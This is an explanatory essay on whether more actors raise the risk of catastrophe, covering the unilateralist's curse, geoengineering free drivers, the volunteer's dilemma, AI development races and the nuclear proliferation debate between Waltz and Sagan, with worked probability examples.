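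At that rate, a dangerous paper gets published about 43 per cent of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes these figures, so the post is right that the risk need not keep rising with the number of rational actors. But a single scientist who followed a simple impression would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time for either kind of paper, and a majority vote of the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. So rational scientists avoid near-certain disaster but do worse as a group than if they let one of them decide.

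The 195 cautious governments in the earlier example did better because their estimates varied in strength, so they could wait for an unusually strong one. The scientists cannot do this because their impressions are only favourable or unfavourable.

The post cites research on US federal auctions, in which firms allowed for the winner's curse very well, as evidence that people can reason in this way. But firms take part in many auctions and lose money when they bid too much. A government deciding on a new technology may never have faced a similar choice, and other countries may suffer most of the harm if it is wrong.

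### Whether acting alone has done more good than harm

Another objection is that the world owes a great deal to people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, also a blog post, gives examples such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would hold back progress.

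Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may not favour their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

But most of these examples do not fit the model, which assumes that people share a goal and disagree about how to achieve it. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals, as did Schindler and the Nazis. As a commenter on the post notes, many officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis is a better example of honest disagreement, but if he had been wrong, most of the harm would have been in his own hospital. His experiment resembles one by a country whose failures mainly affect itself, and variety among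 countries is a safeguard in such cases.

People may also be more likely to remember the rebels who turned out to be right than those who were wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, offers luck as a further explanation. Luck could last through centuries of separate decisions if they all depended on whether science and innovation are good for humanity, because they would then in effect be a single bet that many people made at different times. Winning that bet once is little evidence that it was sensible.

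This explanation cannot be ruled out, but the post has a good point about existing pressure to conform. If governments are already too timid, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to what is best, and removing only the curse would make things worse. The 2013 paper also concedes that conformity helps powerful groups act together, whatever their aims. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which does less harm if any of them might leave.

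The dispute over altered bird flu viruses is a counterexample to the post's claim that people already understand the dangers where caution matters. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) uses research on these viruses to illustrate where the curse is strongest. The usual checks on science, such as peer review, were not designed for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Since there is little data on such a disaster, experts have to rely on models, and their estimates vary widely.

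Armstrong thinks the curse matters much less where institutions can catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because later tests are meant to find problems. Negotiations between states let governments compare their estimates. If an international body would stop a harmful step nine times out of ten, the chance of that step going ahead with five actors would fall from 58 per cent to about 6 per cent. Armstrong would therefore reserve special caution for extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies.

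### How people behave in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who share a goal but have different information do act too often. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Some participants were ordinary people playing games for money. Others were elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, who responded to imaginary situations.

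Participants usually forced a risky event on the group too often. Many did so when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. People also didn't want to be solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back from a step that looked good. This aversion was usually weaker than the tendency to act, but it reduced the excess when only a few people could force the event and they knew the stakes were high.

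Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer model written for a course, gives some figures for one of the games. According to its description, it is based on data from the study. In this game, a prize is in one of two boxes, A or B, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private hint, knows how reliable it is, from 51 to 100 per cent, and must decide how reliable a hint for box B has to be before insisting on it.

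In the model, people in groups of three playing for one cent insist on box B when the hint is at least 76 per cent reliable. The threshold is about four percentage points higher if the prize is a dollar. Group size has almost no effect, and in a group of 50 the threshold for a one-cent prize is only 77 per cent.

The best threshold is about 74 per cent for a group of three and 97 per cent for a group of 50. Groups of three are therefore about right, or slightly too cautious when the prize is larger. If everyone in a group of 50 used the 77 per cent threshold, the group would open box B more than 90 per cent of the time when the prize was in box A. With the 97 per cent threshold, it would make this mistake about 6 per cent of the time, and would still almost always open box B when the prize was there.

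These figures are second-hand, but they match the pattern Lewis and colleagues describe. Caviola, one of the researchers, lists the paper on his website under a different title, *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*, without naming a journal. The new title suggests that people act too often because they fail to think through what the others may know.

If governments behave like the participants, the unilateralist's curse should be mild when only a few states could take a momentous step and severe when many could. A government may be more cautious than a single participant because its decisions usually have to pass through several offices, or less cautious because officials can share the blame.

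### Disagreement about aims

So far, the actors have wanted the same outcome and disagreed about how to get it. But a hot country and a cold one might agree on exactly what one degree of cooling would do and still want different temperatures. Sharing information would not resolve the disagreement, because neither country is making a mistake.

Solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, could create this kind of conflict. The most discussed method is to release sulphate particles from aircraft high in the atmosphere. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free ride, but reflecting sunlight could be so cheap that one country might do it for the whole world. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012) calls such a country a "free driver".

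Suppose four countries want the world to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 degree. The fourth country keeps adding particles until the world has cooled by 1 degree. The others have no reason to add any and no simple way to remove them, so the country that wants the most cooling determines how much the world cools. If a fifth country that wants 1.5 degrees acquires the technology, the world cools by 1.5 degrees. As with errors of judgement, the highest value determines the outcome, and it tends to be higher when more countries can act.

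Weitzman's solution is to allow cooling only if a large enough majority of countries agrees. Suppose each degree of unwanted cooling harms a country three times as much as each degree it wants but doesn't get. A little more cooling then does more good than harm only if over three quarters of countries want it, so a rule requiring a three-quarters majority for every increase would stop at the best level for the group. Weitzman showed that, in his model, a suitable majority rule produces the best outcome for all countries together. But the country that wants the most cooling would have to accept being outvoted, even though it has the most to gain from ignoring the vote.

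*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested the idea of a free driver with participants who preferred different temperatures. As the theory predicts, the groups used more geoengineering than was best for them overall.

In some versions, participants could also counteract one another's geoengineering, which gave those who wanted less cooling a way to resist it. Abatayo and colleagues found that this caused heavy losses and made the results very unequal, and that the damage was greater in larger groups than in pairs. For example, if one country pays to cool the world by a degree and another pays to warm it by a degree, the temperature stays the same and both have wasted their money.

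An experiment like this leaves out much of what real governments can do. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises Weitzman's model for ignoring sanctions and counter-geoengineering. A country that expects its neighbours to stop trading with it may decide the extra cooling is not worth it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) suggests that the threat of one vulnerable country acting alone may also push others to agree on a joint programme first. The free driver might then never have to act, though its wishes would still influence the agreement.

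*Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues that geoengineering is unworkable because a country could cancel out a moderate programme within about five years by deliberately leaking more methane from its natural gas production. This threat may be less credible than the paper suggests. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that stays in the air for about a decade, whereas the sulphate particles used for cooling fall out within a year or two. If the cooling programme stopped, the country that released the methane would have to live with the extra warming.

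### Solar geoengineering in 2026

*The Geoengineering Put* still discusses the use of solar geoengineering as a possibility, and no country is known to have used it on a scale that could change the world's temperature. One reason is probably that the particles used to reflect sunlight would lower the temperature but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. If a programme stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had offset would return within a few years.

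No treaty sets out who may use the technology. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to avoid geoengineering that could harm wildlife, except for small studies. The request is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree to set up a group of experts to study the subject.

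Private companies can act too. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, though the amounts were far too small to affect the climate. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban, but the company went on to launch balloons in the United States, which shows how little a national ban can do on its own.

Experts are also still very unsure what a large programme would do. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* focuses on solar methods partly because their possible outcomes vary more than those of removing carbon dioxide from the air. In the model, this means governments could make large errors, which makes it more likely that one of them would see a benefit where there is none.

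Still, 195 is much too high for the formula here. A programme big enough to cool the planet would need special aircraft making many flights a year for decades, which most countries could not manage. Other governments would notice the flights early and could object, bargain or impose sanctions before the temperature had changed much. They would have no such chance if somebody published instructions for making a dangerous virus.

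## How one country's caution depends on the others

A government that fears sanctions may decide against cooling the planet, so the chance that it acts depends partly on other governments. The formula for independent countries does not account for this, because p has the same value whether there are two countries or 195. A country may do less about a danger if it expects another to deal with it, and it may take more risks if it fears that another will get ahead. An additional country then raises N and also changes p in the countries already there.

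### Waiting for somebody else

Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth and several countries could each deflect it alone. Deflecting it would cost less than the damage any one of them would suffer, so by Barrett's condition each has reason to pay for it. But each would rather another country paid.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Each of N players decides whether to volunteer, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit b. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. Each volunteer loses an amount c, which is smaller than b.

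One solution is for a single country to volunteer while the rest rely on it. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The asteroid is then certain to miss, but there are N such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and the rules of the game give no reason to prefer any of them. If the countries are alike and cannot talk, a more natural solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each volunteers with the same probability p. This probability can represent how unsure the other countries are about what a government will do, so governments need not actually choose at random.

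A country that volunteers gets b − c for certain. A country that holds back gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 volunteers. It will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. The left side is the chance that none of the others volunteers, so in equilibrium that chance is always c/b, however many others there are. It follows that a single country holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N hold back with that probability to the power of N, which gives:

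P(at least one volunteers) = 1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the result when the cost is a fifth of the benefit. The last column shows what would happen if each country still volunteered 80 per cent of the time, as it does when there are only two countries.

| Countries able to act | Chance that a given country acts | Chance that at least one acts | The same with p fixed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
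| 2 | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 55% | 91% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 99.97% |
| 9 | 18% | 84% | Practically certain |
| 195 | 0.8% | 80% | Practically certain |

The asteroid hits only if every country holds back. With two countries, each holds back 20 per cent of the time, so the chance of a hit is 4 per cent. With 195, any one country still faces a 20 per cent chance that the other 194 all hold back, but it almost certainly holds back too, so the chance of a hit is almost 20 per cent. The average number of volunteers is about 1.6 in both cases.

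Volunteering and holding back have the same expected payoff in this equilibrium, so each country can expect b − c, the same as if it had done the job itself. On average, then, a country gains nothing from having 194 others that could also have saved it. Diekmann noted how poor this result is.

*Let George Do It* links the game to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good and are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount. Diekmann's game supports a milder version, since the chance of success never drops below 1 − c/b. That minimum is close to certainty when the burden of a remedy (c) is very small compared with the benefit of averting the danger (b).

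When countries differ, the mixed equilibrium also has the strange consequence that the country with the higher cost relative to its gain acts more often. Suppose deflecting the asteroid would cost country A 10 per cent of what it stands to gain, and country B 50 per cent. A is indifferent between acting and holding back only if B holds back 10 per cent of the time, and B is indifferent only if A holds back 50 per cent of the time. B therefore acts 90 per cent of the time and A only 50 per cent. Real governments would more likely see that A is the obvious one to act, and they could also discuss it. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can communicate freely.

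### Volunteers in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people who played 20 rounds. Everyone earned 1 if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 at stake. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the predictions, larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often than smaller ones.

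Goeree and colleagues explain this with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the option that pays better but sometimes choose the other, especially when the two pay about the same. In *Application*, Bland re-estimated the model from the same data and got nearly identical figures. The table compares the Nash equilibrium with these fitted estimates, not with the raw results. The chance of no volunteer follows from the volunteering rates.

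| Group size | A given person volunteers: Nash | A given person volunteers: fitted | Nobody volunteers: Nash | Nobody volunteers: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In the fitted model, a person who knew that somebody else would volunteer would still do so about 10 per cent of the time. Doing so wastes 0.2, but among 195 such people at least one would almost certainly volunteer. Errors in the model also become rarer as the loss from them grows, so a government is much less likely to deflect an asteroid by mistake.

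Errors are only part of the explanation, because some participants volunteered far more than others, a wider variation than the simple model predicts. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, offers a theoretical reason for this variation. If people dislike not knowing the odds, the chance of success may fall as small groups get bigger, but it reaches 100 per cent in larger groups, where some members always volunteer and others never do.

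In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. In laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer, in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros.

In groups of three, 31 per cent volunteered at the lower cost and 20 per cent at the higher one. In groups of about 100, 21 and 18 per cent did, although the Nash equilibrium is below 1 per cent for both. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. In theory, only about half of these groups should have had one at the lower cost, and a fifth at the higher cost. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, but each group had too many volunteers for luck to explain the result. In the two groups of about 100, about 22 and 17 people paid for something that one person could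 have provided. Extra volunteers are less wasteful when an attempt can fail, as a rocket launch can.

The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had found a similar effect in 1968. People were less likely to report a stranger's seizure if they believed more bystanders were present. Kopányi-Peuker points out that each group contained only one real participant and that the experimenters' assistants played the others. The experiment could therefore show that individuals are less willing to help in larger groups, but not that victims are less likely to get help from larger groups.

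For states, Diekmann's finding that each actor becomes less willing to act as groups grow is better supported than his finding that the joint chance of success also falls. Even so, Kopányi-Peuker found no steady decline in willingness as groups grew from 15 to 100 people. The fall in the joint chance of success requires actors to calculate more coldly than people did in these experiments. Governments may come closer to that, since they would be spending billions and answering to their own taxpayers.

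### When everybody has to make an effort

Eradicating a disease is different, because no country can do it for the rest. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied tasks of this kind in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*).

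| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | | | $0.70 |

Nobody in this game has a reason to free ride. If all the others choose 7, a student does best by choosing 7 too, and everyone earns the most. But if one other person chooses 1, a student who chooses 7 earns 10 cents instead of the 70 cents they would have earned by choosing 1. Crawford traces the problem to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could catch rabbits alone.

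In groups of 14 to 16, the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had dropped to the lowest effort. When students played in pairs and kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

The multiplication rule for independent chances helps to explain the contrast. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would be the better choice only if the chance that all the others chose it was above 50 per cent. With one partner, that partner need only be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would have to choose 7 with a probability above 95 per cent. With 195 countries, a government would have to believe that each of the others had a chance above 99.6 per cent of making the effort before it made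 any itself. That is the same chance each country needed for even odds of eradicating a disease.

Large groups did worse with experience. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a low effort, the chance that at least one member does so is 19 per cent in a pair and 79 per cent in a group of 15. Most large groups would therefore fail in the first round, and the members who had tried hard would learn that their extra effort gained them nothing.

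These figures assume that the other countries decide independently. A government that expected all 194 of them to make the same decision would need only 50 per cent confidence in them. Imitation can therefore make a difficult shared task easier to start, provided that countries imitate the right example.

In another part of the experiment, effort cost nothing. In the same large groups, 84 per cent of people then chose 7 in the first round, and 96 per cent did by the fifth. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though the groups had just succeeded together.

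Group size alone did not cause the decline either. In a related game, the result depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one member's low effort could not ruin it. These groups settled near their starting level instead of falling to the lowest one.

The collapse of the large groups seems to contradict Hirshleifer's argument that communities do relatively well under the weakest-link rule. He was right that the rule removes the temptation to leave the work to others, but it does not remove the fear that somebody else will fail, which grows with the number of members. The students also could not talk to one another, and normally learned only the lowest effort after each round. But governments can inspect one another's work and pay for the work in countries most likely to fall behind, as they did against smallpox.

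### Protection that others can undermine

In the students' game, the danger was wasted effort. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem, in which each actor protects itself but remains exposed through others. Their main example is airline luggage. An airline that searches its own passengers' bags may still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to search. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a suitcase that, according to the trial court, started in Malta on another airline and changed planes twice.

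Suppose an airline has a chance p of losing a plane worth L to a bomb in its own passengers' bags if it does not search them, and a chance q of losing it to a bag from a partner airline that does not search. If the partner searches, searching saves the airline pL on average. If the partner does not, searching saves only p(1 − q)L, because the partner's bag would destroy the plane anyway with probability q. When the cost of searching lies between these two amounts, each airline wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both search and one in which neither does.

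With k careless partners, the saving is p(1 − q)^k L, which approaches zero as k grows, so each additional careless country makes caution less worthwhile for all the others.

A few well-connected actors can sometimes tip everyone from carelessness to caution. In a hypothetical example, a crop disease would cost any country it reached $10 billion. Without import checks, each country has a 10 per cent chance of bringing the disease in directly, so checks, which cost $650 million, are worth up to $1 billion. But spores can also blow in from other countries without checks. Five large farming countries each have a 10 per cent chance of infecting any given country this way, and the other 190 each have a 0.1 per cent chance.

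| Countries with import checks | What checks are worth to one of the 190 |
|---|---|
| None | $489 million |
| Two of the five | $603 million |
| Three of the five | $670 million |
| All other countries | $1 billion |

If no country has checks, none wants to be first, not even one of the five. If three of the five start together, checks become worthwhile for every country, including those three, so all 195 end up with checks although only three had to agree. If the countries were more alike, many more would have to start together.

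The first of two important assumptions is that a country can suffer the loss only once. If a second infection did as much extra damage as the first, a country's checks would prevent the same amount of damage whatever other countries did.

The other is that a country's checks do nothing against spores from abroad. If protection also works against what other countries let through, as smallpox vaccination did, those countries' carelessness makes the protection more valuable. When more countries are careless, the others can therefore become more careful if their protection covers threats from abroad, or more careless if it doesn't.

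### Races to be first

Countries can also become less cautious because they want to beat the others. The models of this come from people who fear that whoever first builds a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system may be unable to control it, with disastrous results for everyone.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams that differ in skill. Each chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1, and its speed is its skill minus that level. The fastest team wins. If its level of precautions is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

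Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and each thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leading team can then take precautions no greater than its lead without risking being overtaken. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses precautions of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing anything below 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If skills are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead among N teams is 1/(N + 1). The average risk is then 67 per cent with two teams, 83 per cent with five and 90 per cent with nine.

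Less hostility makes the race safer. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can take precautions of up to twice its lead. Ignorance also lowers the risk. If two hostile teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the risk is 50 per cent instead of 67.

In this model, adding competitors does not always raise the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own skill, and skills range from 0 to 10, so that talent matters far more than cutting corners. Very skilled teams can then take full precautions and still compete, and a race with more teams is more likely to include one. Up to a point, this benefit outweighs the added pressure to cut corners. With complete hostility, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, then rises to 9 per cent with ten and 52 per cent with twenty.

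Only the winner can cause a disaster in this race, so adding teams changes the risk only by changing who wins and how careful the winner is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares that assumption with one in which every competitor might independently cause a disaster. In the second case, the formula for independent countries applies, and each additional competitor adds its own risk.

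The risk added by a reckless country that is behind also depends on whether only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose a careful leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and its rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent risk. The total risk is about 6 per cent if only the winner can cause a disaster, and about 50 per cent if both countries can.

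In the model of Jensen and colleagues, competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. A government or someone else can change the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues solved the game by computer for two players and checked their claims over many parameter values, so their results are observed patterns, not proofs.

Two results hold under both assumptions about who can cause a disaster. First, when the players are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if increasing performance and safety together would make the technology more dangerous. Second, a large enough subsidy to one player brings the risk close to zero, because the other player can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend freely on safety. The subsidy may fail if faster progress is valuable in itself, because the favoured player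 would then keep pushing for performance.

An overwhelming lead for one player makes the race safer whether only the winner or any competitor can cause a disaster, but smaller subsidies have less predictable effects. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two players disagree strongly about how hard safety is to achieve, it is better to subsidise the one who thinks it is harder. This no longer holds if any competitor can cause one. Helping a player who is slightly more careful or more productive can even raise the risk, because the rival may respond by cutting corners.

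### When a larger disaster does not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competitors would keep racing no matter how bad the possible disaster was, because a country that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival causes it.

Suppose two countries can each launch a dangerous technology at a cost of 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe, in which case the first to launch wins a prize of 100. If it is unsafe, both lose 500. The first to launch can expect 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, while a country that waits and lets its rival launch can expect −100. Launching first is therefore better by 70 than letting the rival launch, though both would be better off if neither launched.

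If the disaster meant a loss of 5,000 instead, the first to launch could expect −930 and the other −1,000, which is still a difference of 70. The loss appears on both sides and cancels out, so in Tan's model it doesn't discourage a launch. A country with a rival will launch first for any prize worth more than 12.5, while a country with no rival would need a prize of at least 137.5 to make the original gamble worthwhile. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. He contrasts this with deterrence between nuclear states, where a country that holds back can expect to survive.

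One of his remedies is for the winner to share the prize. In this example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of it for the countries to wait as long as is best for both together.

The cancellation depends on the technology being equally dangerous whoever launches it. If a country thought its own launch had an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's had a 90 per cent chance, a disaster loss of 500 would reduce the advantage of launching first from 70 to 20. At a loss of 5,000, the country would rather let its rival launch first. Tan emphasises the opposite case, in which each country believes it is the more careful one, so a worse disaster gives both a stronger reason to hurry. That belief is probably more common, since few governments or companies think their rivals are safer than themselves.

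The argument also assumes that if one country waits, the other will launch. Tan acknowledges that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a different result in 2025 when they modeled the choice of whether to start racing at all. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because a country gains far more from waiting when that can stop the race than when its rival is about to launch anyway.

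Tan says that the cancellation extends to more than two players, but does not work out how the number of players affects the expectation that somebody will launch. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 500, launching is the better choice if the chance that somebody else will launch is above 30 per cent. If each of the others has an independent 5 per cent chance of launching, a country with one rival should wait, but a country with seven should launch. If the loss is 5,000, a country should wait unless it has at least 52 rivals. A worse disaster therefore does discourage launching, but less so as the number of possible launchers grows. Each country's chance of launching would not stay at 5 per cent, because once launching is the better choice for one country, it is also the better choice for all the others in the same position.

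## Nuclear weapons: does each additional state add risk?

Unlike the competitors in Tan's race, nuclear states have a strong reason to hold back, because attacking one another risks their own destruction. Some scholars therefore think that nuclear weapons make governments more careful, and that a world with more nuclear states could be safer. Others think that each new nuclear state is one more place where something can go wrong. This is the longest-running argument about whether more actors mean more danger. Knopf notes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that the press and public in most countries assume that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but security specialists disagree about whether it is.

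Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia held about 83 per cent of those stockpiles.

A war needs two sides, so the number of pairs of states may matter as much as the number of states. N states make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so nine states make 36 pairs, ten make 45 and eighteen make 153. Doubling the number of states more than quadruples the number of pairs.

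Most of the 36 pairs, such as Britain and France or Israel and India, are little cause for worry. Five pairs stand out as hostile: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and China. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs, but the danger would depend mostly on who its enemies were. A nuclear Iran, for example, would add two obviously hostile pairs, with Israel and the United States.

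### Waltz's case for a slow spread

The best-known optimist is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that governments start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make the possible losses unbearable. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to a country. If the country would lose 5 by failing, attacking is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above one in three. If it would lose 1,000, the chance has to be above 99 per cent. Even a small chance of retaliation is therefore enough to deter an attack.

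For the same reason, Waltz thought that a small arsenal could deter a large one. A poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies guess how many more it had. In 1962, American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but could not guarantee the rest. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten warheads, it has only a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten.

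Waltz did not think new nuclear states would behave worse than old ones. He pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many Westerners considered irrational, both became cautious when foreign force threatened their rule. He also argued that highly unstable governments were unlikely to start a weapons programme, because it takes many years to produce results, though a programme begun in stable times might still succeed during later turmoil. And he thought a country with a few warheads had good reason to keep them safe, because an accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation.

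He admitted that a small state might use its weapons, but he thought the great powers would stay out, so the disaster would be regional. In his view, nuclear use by a small state was therefore not a true weakest-link case. That is less certain today, because some climate researchers think smoke from burning cities could reduce harvests far from a regional nuclear war, though they disagree about how much.

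Waltz preferred that nuclear weapons spread slowly, rather than quickly or not at all, because governments needed time to learn how to live with them. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and imagined a future with ten, twelve or eighteen. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, while South Africa built a few bombs and then gave them up.

Waltz also thought that two great powers were safer than several, because each knew its main enemy and could judge that enemy's strength. With three or more, he argued, alliances shift and governments miscalculate. He believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would not create new great powers, because a great power also needs enormous wealth and conventional forces. China now has both. According to Kristensen and Korda, it also has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia,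 although far fewer warheads. By Waltz's reasoning, a third great power could make the world more dangerous even if another small nuclear state did not.

### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, accepts in *More Will Be Worse* (a chapter revised from a 1994 article) that governments have good reasons to avoid nuclear war. But he argues that the armed forces and government departments that handle the weapons follow routines, defend their own interests and see only part of the situation. A state can therefore act in a way its leaders would not have chosen.

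According to Sagan, deterrence between two states has three requirements. One state must not attack while the other is still building its weapons, both must have forces that can survive a first strike, and neither arsenal can be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet all three because doing so was in their interest, but Sagan doubts that they will meet any of them.

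Sagan expects military officers to be more willing than civilians to start a preventive war, attacking a rival before it becomes stronger. Their training and choice of career make them more likely to think that war is inevitable and better fought early. They focus more on defeating the enemy than on the diplomatic and moral drawbacks, prefer offensive plans, and leave the peace afterwards to politicians. These tendencies matter most where officers run the government or strongly influence it, as they did in several countries that had or wanted nuclear weapons.

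Waltz thought attacks on nuclear programmes unlikely because a country could rebuild what it lost. He argued that Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor had only made Arab states more determined to get the bomb. But governments have attacked them more often than his argument suggests. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* mentions more than ten military strikes, and notes that many of the programmes in the study were peaceful and under international inspection. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Optimists can reply that these strikes did not lead to nuclear war, and that some of the countries involved would have fought anyway.

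Sagan's second requirement is relevant to the ten hidden warheads. The 35 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the attacker's chances of destroying each warhead are independent. If the army keeps all ten at one base because that is easier to guard, a single strike could destroy them all.

To assess the risk of accidents, Sagan starts with the United States, where civilian control is strong and the armed forces are highly professional. If serious failures happen there, he expects worse ones in other countries. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from a California base where crews had armed other missiles with nuclear warheads. At a Montana base, staff gave themselves the ability to launch missiles without the usual outside control.

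A critic could object that many of these American problems came from having a large arsenal on high alert, and that a new nuclear state may have a small one that isn't on high alert. Sagan partly agrees. He thinks the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads stored apart from their missiles, and civilians in charge of the warheads. China has long stored most of its warheads separately, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads may now be with operational forces.

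If Sagan is right that new nuclear states are more accident-prone, another would add more risk than the average existing one does. If each of nine states has a 0.1 per cent chance of a nuclear accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 0.9 per cent. A tenth state with a 1 per cent chance would raise this to about 1.9 per cent.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true of Waltz's strongest claim, that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero. But his case for letting nuclear weapons spread could still hold after a single failure if the weapons had prevented enough other wars.

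### Deliberate and accidental war

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, Intriligator and Brito (1981) separated deliberate wars from accidental ones. An additional nuclear state brings more chances of an accident but may also make a deliberate attack less attractive, so the total risk can rise or fall.

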